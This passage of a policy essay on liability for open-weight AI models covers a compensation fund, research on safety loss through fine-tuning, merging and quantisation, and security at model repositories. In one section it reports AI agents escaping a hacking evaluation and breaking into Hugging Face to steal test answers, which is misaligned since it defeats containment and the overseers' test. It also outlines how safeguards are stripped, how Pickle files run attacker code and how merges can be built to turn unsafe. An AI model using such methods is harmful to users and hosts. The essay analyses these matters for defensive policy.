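| Who pays in | Manufacturers, per dose | Deployers, per user, with a contribution from the public funder |
| Who can claim | People injured by a covered vaccine | People physically injured by a system built on a model from the repository |
| What they must show | A listed injury within the time limit, or evidence of causation | A listed kind of bad answer and a matching injury, or evidence of causation |
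| Right to sue | Generally only after using the programme | Only after using the fund |

The levy would be difficult to design. A charge per download would not reflect use well, since one copy might serve a million patients and another might run only on a student's laptop. A charge on deployers would track use more closely. In the earlier example, it would be €2 per user plus running costs. A small share of each research grant would not raise enough. One per cent of OpenEuroLLM's EU funding would be about €206,500, enough to pay for roughly one of the 20 injuries.

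The table would also be harder to write. Doctors can study millions of people who received nearly identical vaccines, but the same model can give different answers to similar questions, and a new derivative may appear every week. The fund could start with mistakes that pharmacists already understand. One entry might cover serious bleeding within two weeks after an assistant recommends ibuprofen, without a warning, to someone taking warfarin. The clinic would have to keep the conversation and record which version of the model it used, or the patient might be unable to prove what the assistant recommended.

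The severity rule would also need to change. Under the vaccine programme's rule, the patient would receive nothing for bleeding they recovered from within six months without surgery. A lower threshold would be fairer but would bring many more claims.

A deeper difference between the two cases is that even a well-made vaccine, given correctly, will injure a few people, while the clinic could have found its model's fault by asking one question. Lawsuits also drove some vaccine manufacturers out of the market, but there is no comparable evidence yet that they are driving public developers away from open models. The case for a fund therefore depends more on patients who cannot get compensation than on a need to protect developers.

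### Whether a fund would make people careless

If the fund pays for every injury, the clinic has less reason to test its assistant, a problem insurers call moral hazard. Suppose a clinic has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an injury that costs €200,000, so the expected cost is €2,000 a year. A test that would remove the risk costs €1,000 for two days of a pharmacist's time. The clinic would save money by testing if it had to pay for the injury, but not if the fund paid and the clinic faced no consequences.

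The usual reply is that the fund can pay the patient first and then recover the money from whoever was careless. The vaccine law already has such a rule. The trust fund takes over the injured person's legal rights and can recover up to the amount it paid, although other parts of the law limit claims against manufacturers. In the clinic's case, let r be the share of injuries for which the fund recovers the full cost. Testing saves the clinic money if:

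r × €2,000 > €1,000

So the fund would have to recover its money in more than half of cases. If the consortium had published its test and the clinic could run it in half a day for €250, recovery in more than one case in eight would be enough. A compensation fund therefore works better when tests are cheap.

If the fund tried to recover its payment from whoever was at fault, fault would still have to be argued, but the patient wouldn't have to wait for the result. The fund could also argue the case better than the patient, because it could employ experts, compare similar cases and demand the intermediate models from the repository. It would still recover little from the volunteer, who would therefore have little financial reason to be careful, but the same is true of ordinary lawsuits against people without money.

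The fund could also charge less to deployers that test their systems. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* warns that a government agency would find it hard to set accurate prices, because estimating risks is expensive and the companies know more about their own systems than the agency does. A simple discount for running a published test would be less precise but much easier to administer.

The fund should pay patients even when the model that harmed them lacks a complete lineage or test record, and it should recover more from a clinic that chose an undocumented model. Covering only models with both records would give contributors a reason to supply them, but it would punish patients for records they had no way to check.

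## Whether safety survives fine-tuning and recombination

A fund that pays the patient first still has to decide whom to recover the money from, and that depends partly on who could have kept the drug warnings intact. If a developer can build a safety property that survives other people's changes to the model, one careful developer can protect everyone downstream, and there is a strong case for making the developer responsible. If any small change can destroy that property, a test of the original model is weak evidence about a derivative, and whoever made the last change has to test again.

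In experiments so far, ordinary fine-tuning has often weakened a model's refusals, sometimes slightly and sometimes almost completely. People who modify a model can often repair this accidental damage if they check for it. With enough effort, people can undo any safeguard, but some take far more effort than others.

### Ordinary fine-tuning

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can make it less safe. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on such data, including Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst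 rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Training in larger steps or smaller batches generally made the damage worse. Mixing 250 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 21.8%, still well above the original 5.5%, and 1,000 examples did no better. Qi and colleagues concluded that a company fine-tuning a model for a school tutoring app should invest as much in safety as the original developer did.

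Newer models have the same problem. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, with one pass through each. They measured each model's average refusal rate for harmful requests across seven tests. The table gives the original rate and the change in percentage points after fine-tuning.

| Original model | Before | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
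|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused fewer harmful requests than the originals. Training on code cut one model's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6% but hardly affected another's. All 16 runs used a tiny fraction of the original training compute, so none would come near the EU's one-third threshold.

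In a separate case study, Seth and colleagues built a model much like the university's in the clinic example by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions held steady, so a university that checked only that score would have missed the fall in its refusal rate on one standard test, from 87.0% to 57.5%.

These tests measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. The clinic's patient asked an innocent question and needed a warning without asking for one. Fine-tuning on good medical text could weaken refusals while preserving or even improving drug warnings, so the refusal figures are only indirect evidence about the patient's case.

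General tests can also miss damage in a particular field. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned another model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only 4 points, to 87.5%. When they tried to get it to discriminate between borrowers, it never refused, and it gave reasons based on characteristics such as sex or religion in 95.8% of its answers. Before fine-tuning, it had refused in only 8.3% of cases and given discriminatory reasons in 66.7%, so the general test would have missed the problem even then.

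### Public fine-tunes and longer training

Researchers usually study fine-tunes they made themselves, which may not resemble the ones people upload. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) instead tested models from Hugging Face, comparing seven public fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B with the developers' own chat versions on 15 sets of test questions.

The Llama group averaged 4.9 points lower than the original model on a 100-point safety scale. That average includes the raw model from before Meta trained it for chat, which isn't really a fine-tune. Without it, the drop is about 3.1 points. Individual Llama fine-tunes ranged from 14.2 points worse to 6.2 points better. The Qwen group scored slightly better than its original on average, though one model was 13.5 points worse and another 18.5 points better. Other damage was more consistent. General knowledge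 and reasoning fell by more than 9 points in both groups, and the Qwen fine-tunes were much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

So accidental safety loss among public models may be milder than the laboratory results suggest. But Han and Takahashi chose models with good documentation, and developers who document their models carefully may also train them carefully. Their measurements are also noisy. Three AI models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. One model that its maker had deliberately built to refuse less scored just 1.9 points below the original on safety, so differences of a few points are hard to interpret. A model's stated task and the safety notes on its page predicted its performance poorly.

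The strongest evidence that fine-tuning doesn't always make models less safe comes from Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets for five passes, and tested them on 1,840 safety questions after each pass. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and then less common. Both models with 8 billion parameters ended about as safe as they had started. Only the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, ended less safe on average.

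This matters because Seth and colleagues stopped training after one pass, as Qi and colleagues usually did. Some of the loss of safety that Seth and colleagues measured might have disappeared with more training, and people would probably use the later versions, which did best at their tasks. But a model can also produce fewer harmful answers because it has become worse at answering anything, which is how Qi and colleagues explained a similar pattern in their longer runs.

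Safety tests can also give wrong results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered safety questions with a single letter. An automated judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

The studies disagree about which original models best keep their safety when modified. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compares several kinds of adapter and reports that Llama kept its safety best, while Gemma got worse in all 11 categories of harm. In Seth and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model lost the most safety, and Gemma lost less than either Llama model when trained on the same data. The adapters, data and tests differed between the studies, so a developer choosing a model to modify cannot yet rely on its general reputation for robustness.

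*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations for why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small share of the parameters. If later training makes the model start every answer helpfully, it may never begin to refuse. Another is that the model tends to drift back towards what it learned in its original training, which involved far more text than its safety training. A third concerns how closely the new data resembles the data used for safety training. These explanations are compatible, and each gives both the original developer and the modifier something to work on.

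### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on code with security flaws and then asked it about unrelated subjects. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers (ones that conflict with what people want from it) 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. When the researchers presented nearly the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared.

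That control experiment is evidence that screening training data by content alone is not enough. The model apparently learned from the intentions the examples implied, as well as from the code.

The effect also occurs in larger models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 on risky financial data, and misaligned answers rose from none to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran partly corrected this, but at least 20.8% of answers remained misaligned.

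*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that other researchers have found the effect in several families of models, even with the smallest possible adapters. But the measured rate can change greatly when a different judge scores the same answers, and it doesn't always separate misbehaviour from a general loss of ability. The paper therefore compares each harmful fine-tune with a matching harmless one, which earlier work often lacked.

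Most modifiers do not train on deliberately bad examples, so these rates do not describe what usually happens. The danger for a well-meaning university is a dataset that contains some bad advice. In the persona experiments, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more fields increased the general misbehaviour.

Both sides of the dispute over responsibility can use this research. In Qwen2.5-14B, the misbehaviour depended on an internal pattern that existed before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while editing the parameters afterwards did not remove the tendency. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that the original model's internal response to a question helped predict how well the fine-tuned model would answer it. So the weakness comes partly from the original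 model, but the best time to prevent the harm is during fine-tuning, when only the modifier is present. The developer could help by locating such patterns and publishing them with the model.

### Safeguards meant to last

Filtering the original training data has the best record of surviving fine-tuning and recombination. Further training can bring out dangerous knowledge that a model has learned to withhold, but someone has to teach a filtered model that knowledge first.

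*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models with 6.9 billion parameters and found that filtering their pretraining data could limit knowledge related to biological threats about as well as existing safeguards applied later. Undoing the effect of filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing other safeguards, according to research reviewed in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). In one of the reviewed studies, filtering also reduced the unwanted knowledge more in larger models, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters, so it would be risky to assume that the trend continues in models hundreds of times larger.

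*Deep Ignorance* reports that a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if a user supplies it in the prompt, so developers would need other safeguards as well. Casper and colleagues conclude that the effects of filtering last when it removes a whole area of science or engineering, but not when it targets a simple tendency, such as toxic language, or a very specialised scientific topic. They also cite a failed attempt to filter the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

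The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Other researchers later showed that further training could improve some of the abilities this filter was meant to limit. It is hard to tell how much the filter achieved, because nobody knows how well an unfiltered version would have done. A public programme such as Genesis, which wants outside teams to fine-tune its scientific models, would face the same problem.

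Developers can also train a model to forget something it has learned, which is called unlearning. Further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*.

A third approach, tamper-resistant training, exposes the model to simulated modifications during safety training so that it learns to withstand real ones. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest independent test of this approach. The researchers modified 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying many settings for each, and scored from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly the modified models complied with harmful requests. They counted a modification only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model reached at least 0.74, including five that other researchers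 had specially protected.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven protective methods themselves to three models. None withstood the full range of attacks. One method reduced the average score on deliberate attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 for one model, but had no effect on the other two. A version released by the method's inventors also scored much lower on the general test, at about 0.18 against 0.45 for the unprotected model. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as those with 8 billion.

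Inventors of tamper-resistance methods often report that they hold for thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attack the same kinds of protection, the best last several hundred steps. A public repository should therefore be cautious about a contributor's own claim that a model is tamper-resistant.

Protection that fails against an attacker may still help someone who modifies a model without intending harm. When Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on harmless data, the average harm score was 0.35 for the unprotected model and 0.26 for one of the protected versions. These scores come from the worst settings they could find, so typical accidents should be milder. Against a much weaker deliberate attack, one method reduced the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model. It makes sense to judge these methods separately on accidents and attacks, and a developer's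 duty to use them would be easier to defend for accidents.

### Repairing a fine-tuned model

Whoever finds the damage can sometimes repair it. Seth and colleagues compared three main approaches on models whose parameters they could change. The first calculates how safety training changed another copy of the original model and adds that change to the fine-tuned model, which takes seconds. The second repeats the fine-tuning with extra protection, so it is only available to someone who has the training data. The third trains the fine-tuned model to avoid harmful answers.

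For the 8-billion-parameter Llama after legal training, these raised the refusal rate from 51.9% to 72.8%, 93.6% and 82.8% respectively. For the smaller Llama after training on code, they raised it from 13.6% to 68.0%, 89.0% and 99.1%. The original had refused only 78.1% of the same harmful requests, so 99.1% is not clearly a success. The model may also be refusing harmless requests, which requires a separate test.

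Many of the methods that Seth and colleagues tried barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning when applied to a different family of models, and one reduced a model's maths score to zero. Testing only general safety can also make a failed repair look successful. After repair, the loan model refused 97.5% of general harmful requests, more than the original did, but it still refused only 8.3% of requests to discriminate, and its answers contained discriminatory reasons 83.3% of the time.

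Han and Takahashi propose a way to restore safety lost in fine-tuning that would suit a public developer. They calculate a small adapter once from the original chat model, and anyone can attach it to other fine-tunes in the same family without more training. On the small Llama models, the adapter raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it, while refusals of harmless requests increased slightly. But three of the fine-tunes got worse overall. On models with 27 billion parameters, the safety score rose by 5.6 points and the score for accepting harmless requests fell by 7.6. Han and Takahashi used a fixed list of questions and did not test whether determined users could get around the repair.

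The consortium could publish an adapter like this beside its model. The university would still have to attach it and check the result, because some models got worse despite the average improvement, and its own could be one of them.

### How averaging can remove a warning

Merging can destroy a behaviour that both of the merged models have. A very simplified model shows how.

Suppose a model needs two steps to warn about warfarin and ibuprofen. It must recognise the combination, with strength u, and turn that recognition into a warning, with strength v. It has two internal paths for doing this, and the total strength of the warning is:

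s = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The warning appears if s is at least 0.8. The university's model uses only the first path: u₁ and v₁ are 1 and the other two numbers are 0, so s = 1. The conversational fine-tune has shifted the behaviour to the second path, so its u₂ and v₂ are 1 and the others are 0. This also gives s = 1, so both models give the warning.

When the volunteer averages them, all four numbers become 0.5. Each path now contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so s = 0.5 and the warning disappears. This happens because averaging treats each parameter separately, even though the parameters along a path are multiplied together.

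Models fine-tuned from the same original usually have weights close to the original's, which is why merging them often works. But nobody can predict which behaviours will change.

Larger changes also have more effect on the average, so the conversational fine-tune will dominate if it moved its parameters ten times as far as the university's did. Some merging methods, such as TIES, also discard information on purpose. TIES removes the smallest changes and then settles cases where two models moved a parameter in opposite directions, as *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) explains. This reduces conflict between the models, but it could also remove a safety behaviour that depends on many small changes.

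### Merged models in experiments

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the clinic's situation. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, one to classify how harmful medical requests were and the other to refuse disguised harmful requests. They then merged the two in four common ways. The merged models still refused 81–85% of the disguised requests but correctly classified at most 12.9% of the medical ones.

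A model that had lost most of its medical judgement would therefore have passed a general refusal test. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the two fine-tunes having made changes of different sizes. This is a single case with a very small model, so the exact figures may not hold for a model eight times larger.

Some merges do not visibly weaken a model's safety. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), researchers merged every pair of five Llama-2 fine-tunes, making ten merged models at each of two sizes. On average, 0.0% of plain harmful requests succeeded. This is good evidence that merging does not automatically remove refusals, at least in an older model with strong refusals.

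But *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) concludes that researchers have underestimated the damage from merging because they checked only whether models refuse a fixed list of requests, while real attackers adapt. For a clinic, it matters more that none of those requests came from an ordinary patient with a prescription.

People can also average a chat model with the raw model it came from. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports results for two models at a range of mixing weights. Scores on a test of toxic language got worse as the raw model's share increased, until they reached about the raw model's level. Knowledge of hazardous subjects hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge can never be less safe than the raw model, which is already public. The results support this for those two tests, but averaging doesn't guarantee it, as the example of the two paths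 shows. Matching the raw model's safety would also do little to protect a patient, because the raw model may never have given reliable warnings.

Any damage from these ordinary merges was accidental. But someone could deliberately build models that pass tests individually and fail once merged, as *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) demonstrates. A merged model may also inherit hidden triggers from one of its source models, and ordinary tests are unlikely to set them off.

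Stacked adapters create a similar problem because their changes add up. If someone attaches two adapters, B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, to the same weight matrix W, the model runs on W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, a combination that neither contributor may have tested. *When Skills Meet Safety* cites research on a weakness in safety training that comes from combining adapters. A repository that tests each adapter alone would miss this weakness.

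Testing every combination of adapters quickly becomes impossible. Twenty adapters can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the strength of each adapter can also vary. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that merged models may show unsafe behaviour that the original models did not, and that nobody can test every input. This is a strong argument for making whoever chooses a combination responsible for testing it.

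### Compressed models

The rounding in quantisation alone may weaken a model's safety, according to *Aligned but Fragile* (2026). Users who think of the compressed file as the same model may not retest it.

The usual check on a compressed model is whether it still predicts text well. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes research in which models passed this check but no longer refused harmful requests. In other studies, safety weaknesses appeared only after compression to 4 bits, and up to 83% of the information that a model had been trained to forget came back. These findings show what can happen, but a clinic can't tell from them how often it does. Still, they show that a quality score cannot replace a safety test, as *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) states in its title.

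How a model is quantised also matters. Some methods only round the model's numbers, while others train it further on a set of examples at the same time. *Q-resafe* (2025) measures safety separately for the two kinds, which helps to show whether the rounding or the extra data made the model less safe.

*Q-realign* (2026) describes a way to restore a fine-tuned model's safety behaviour during compression by adjusting the rounding. The method took 40 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters on one consumer graphics card, a card that many clinics or their suppliers could afford. The clinic should still test the exact file it plans to use, whoever compressed it.

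### Finding which change did the damage

An investigator with all the models in the clinic example could test each one. Suppose the test has 200 questions in which someone taking one drug asks about another that is dangerous to combine with it. A model passes a question if it refuses to recommend the second drug without a warning. The table shows two invented sets of refusal rates.

| Model | Case A | Case B |
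|---|---|---|
| Consortium's original | 97% | 97% |
| University's fine-tune | 94% | 55% |
| Conversational fine-tune | 91% | 96% |
| Midpoint of the two fine-tunes | 92.5% | 75.5% |
| Volunteer's merge | 52% | 74% |

In Case B, the university's fine-tuning caused most of the loss in safety. The merge scored close to the midpoint, as one would expect if it had retained half of that loss. The volunteer's model was safer than the university's, but still not safe.

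In Case A, both fine-tuned models still had good refusal rates, but the merged model's rate was 40.5 points below their average. The failure appeared when the volunteer combined them. Even a harmless merge can have a refusal rate that differs from the average, but a gap this large would be difficult to explain by anything other than the merge, provided the investigator used the same questions and settings throughout.

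Small differences need more care. If the investigator treats the tests as independent samples, the 95% margin for the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n questions, is roughly:

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

For the original and the university's model in Case A, this gives a margin of about 4 points. Their scores differ by only 3, so the university may not have weakened the warnings. The conversational fine-tune scored 6 points below the original, more than the margin of 4 to 5 points, so that fine-tuning probably did weaken them.

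Case A locates the failure at the merge, but it doesn't show that the volunteer alone caused it. The merge would not have failed if either fine-tune had changed the model in a different way. Further experiments could separate the possibilities:

- The investigator could average the original with each fine-tune separately. If both results still gave the warnings, only the combination would be at fault.
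- The investigator could merge the university's model with ten other conversational fine-tunes. If nine of those merges failed, the university had probably made the warnings fragile, even though its own model passed the test. If none of them failed, the volunteer was unlucky in the choice of partner.
- The university could repeat its fine-tuning with some drug warnings mixed into the data. If merges of the new version then kept the warnings, the university had a cheap precaution available.
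- Someone could repeat the whole chain with a different original. If the warnings survived, the consortium's model may have been unusually fragile.

If the clinic used a 4-bit copy, the investigator would need to test that copy as well. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) suggests adding random noise to the uncompressed model as a control, matched in size to the compression error. If the noise damaged safety as much as the compression did, the model was probably fragile to small changes in general, and the choice of quantisation method would matter less.

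In Case A, the university, the stranger who made the conversational fine-tune and the volunteer each contributed something without which the warning would have survived. Experiments can show what each of them changed and which precautions would have worked. Even with all of these results, people would still have to judge how much care each of them owed to a patient they had never heard of.

### A result that would settle the question

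The evidence is already fairly clear that no current safeguard in an open-weight model withstands a skilled person who deliberately tries to remove it. A duty on upstream developers can therefore only make safeguards harder to remove or keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

When safety is lost by accident, it matters whether the loss depends mainly on the original model or on the change made to it. Seth and colleagues' table allows a rough estimate, because all four models have results for fine-tuning on maths, code and general instructions, giving 12 fine-tunes. About half of the variation in lost refusals is associated with the kind of data, a quarter with the choice of original model, and the last quarter with the combination of the two or with chance. Twelve single runs are far too few to rely on, but the split suggests that both developers and modifiers have substantial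 influence.

A better experiment would apply the same hundred ordinary changes to each of perhaps ten original public models, including medical and legal fine-tunes, merges with popular chat models, and 4-bit compression. People with no connection to the developers would choose the changes and set the pass mark in advance. They would test general refusals and specific behaviours such as drug warnings, and pharmacists would check a sample of the automated judgements.

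If some original models kept their warnings through 95 or more of the hundred changes while others regularly lost them, the developers' methods would explain the difference, and it would be reasonable to require public developers to use the methods that worked. If every original model lost its warnings after some ordinary changes, and nobody could predict which, only testing the finished model would protect patients. Whoever made the last change or put the model to use would have to be responsible for that test.

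The losses might also be predictable, for example if medical fine-tunes were nearly always safe and merges with chat models often were not. The consortium could then publish a list of risky changes with its model, and the volunteer would have been on notice that this merge needed its drug warnings tested before anyone else used it.

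## What a repository can detect before people download a model

The volunteer could have tested the merged model's drug warnings before uploading it, and the ministry could have done so before listing it. Whether the ministry should have a duty to test depends partly on which faults a host can find. If hosts can find dangerous models reliably and at a reasonable cost, the case for holding them responsible is strong. If they can't, such a duty would mainly produce false reassurance, and the people who make and use the models would have to prevent the harm.

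### Three incidents at Hugging Face

In May 2026, someone uploaded a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter to Hugging Face, with a description copied almost word for word from the real one. The main difference was an instruction to run an extra program, which on Windows fetched malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports that a security company found the fake on 7 May and reported it, and that Hugging Face removed it. In under 18 hours, the fake had recorded about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes and topped the site's trending list. HiddenLayer calls these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The names of 657 of the accounts that liked it followed one of two automatic patterns, so there may have been far fewer real victims than downloads.

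Hugging Face let someone impersonate OpenAI, and its trending list then promoted the fake repository. Scanning the upload would have helped only partly, because the program in it fetched its instructions from another website, where the attacker could change them without changing anything on Hugging Face. But HiddenLayer found a nearly identical program in six repositories that a linked account had uploaded on 24 April. A host that had detected those copies might have recognised the May version.

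In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills when they escaped from their test environment, and they apparently went to Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. They got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine for processing uploads, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and reports that most of the agents' 17,600 recorded actions failed.

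Hugging Face's monitoring detected the break-in, and the company disclosed it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered public models. The company reported in a later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which seemed connected to the test.

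The agents got in through the system that opened and processed uploads. Inspecting models therefore exposes a ministry to a risk that it would largely avoid by only storing them, so it should inspect them on machines with no access to the rest of its network. These agents wanted test answers, but an attacker with similar access might try to replace a popular model with an altered one, which the ministry would miss if it checked models only at upload.

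In the third case, the model itself was dangerous, whether or not its file contained malware. By November, Hugging Face had removed a model marketed for cyberattacks, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards had been removed, and many were still there in November.

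Anyone could have found those 6,500 models by searching for the tags. Deciding which ones to remove is harder for the host, because a model that rarely refuses can also help defenders, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face after the July break-in.

### Safer formats and file scanners

Pickle, a common format for AI models, stores instructions for rebuilding a model in a computer's memory. The program that opens the file carries out these instructions, which can call almost any function available on the computer. The calls normally put the model's layers together, but an attacker can add instructions that run commands with the same access to files and passwords as the person who opened the model.

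Formats such as Safetensors and GGUF hold only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so opening a file doesn't run the uploader's code. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found that 9.3% still used Pickle, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. A host that refused Pickle files would therefore turn away fairly few contributors, and many of those could convert their models. Refusing Pickle is probably the easiest protection for a host to adopt, because the host doesn't need to detect anything. It would not have stopped the fake Privacy Filter, where the danger was in a separate program alongside the model.

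If a host does accept files that can carry code, it can use a static scanner, which reads the instructions without running them and compares the functions they call with lists of dangerous or permitted ones. Attackers and honest developers use many of the same functions, so a scanner can flag harmless files. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 popular files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found that all of them were harmless. Most were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, a family of models that recognise objects in images, and used a suspicious-looking function to rebuild the model.

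A dynamic scanner opens and runs the model in a sealed-off environment and records what it does, such as reading a password file and then contacting an outside server. Disguising the instructions doesn't help the attacker much, because the harmful action looks the same. But the scanner can miss an attack that waits for a certain date or input, or that works only on a different operating system.

### Signatures, provenance and the XZ Utils backdoor

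A digital signature lets people check that a file has not changed since a particular publisher signed it. The publisher's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and uses a secret key to produce a signature from it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file. If someone changes even one parameter, the hash changes and the check fails.

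Signatures could have helped in two of the three incidents. If OpenAI signed its models, anyone who checked the fake Privacy Filter against OpenAI's public key would have found its signature missing or invalid. After the July break-in, users could have confirmed for themselves that popular models were unaltered, provided the publishers kept their secret keys away from Hugging Face's systems.

Fingerprints are also useful when a catalogue links to files stored elsewhere, as AIKosh seems to do for some entries. If AIKosh reviewed a model and then linked to Hugging Face, the contributor could later replace the file. AIKosh would need to record the fingerprint of the version it reviewed and link to that exact version.

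A provenance record describes how someone made a file, including the parent models, data and code they used. It is harder to falsify if the system that made the file produces and signs the record automatically. If the file is a merge of two models, the host can also repeat the arithmetic on the parent models, which takes minutes, and check that the result matches the upload. Fine-tuning is harder to reproduce exactly, because many processors sharing the work may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding.

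A file can have a valid signature and an accurate provenance record and still be dangerous, as the XZ Utils backdoor showed in 2024. XZ Utils is free compression software included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began submitting improvements in 2021 and earned enough trust to become one of the project's maintainers. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden way for an attacker to run commands on other people's computers. Both had genuine signatures because Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases.

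Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He made it public on 29 March, before it had reached most of the stable versions of Linux that businesses use.

A provenance check that automatically compared the released package with the project's public source code might have revealed the problem earlier, because part of the malicious code was only in the package. The rest was in the public source code, disguised as test files.

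Models are even harder to review than source code, because nobody can read through billions of parameters and see that a model will recommend ibuprofen to someone taking warfarin. If the volunteer in the clinic example had signed the merge and accurately recorded both parent models, the clinic would have known exactly where the model came from, which is useful for recalls, but not that the warning was gone.

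### How well malware scanners work

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) compares several tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless files that other researchers had collected. The table shows five of the tools. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, and Ali and Case developed ModelShield, the only dynamic scanner of the five.

| Scanner | Malicious files found, of 84 | False alarms, of 252 |
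|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 |

ModelShield missed 37 files, but 23 of them did nothing harmful when run, including 16 that only printed a message. Another nine needed Windows or software that was not installed. ModelShield raised no false alarms on the 252 harmless files, but that sample is too small to rule out a true false-alarm rate of around 1%.

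The results also depend on who does the testing. Qin and colleagues used nearly all the same malicious files as Ali and Case in a larger test of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. Yet Fickling missed 98% of the malicious files in one study and about 1% in the other. Ali and Case measured a 6% false-alarm rate for PickleScan, while Qin and colleagues measured 28.7%, possibly because the two teams treated its milder warnings differently. A ministry should therefore test a scanner on its own models, with its own settings, before relying on published figures.

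Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, uses a language model to judge how a file uses each suspicious function. It found all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones. But with a different language model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92.

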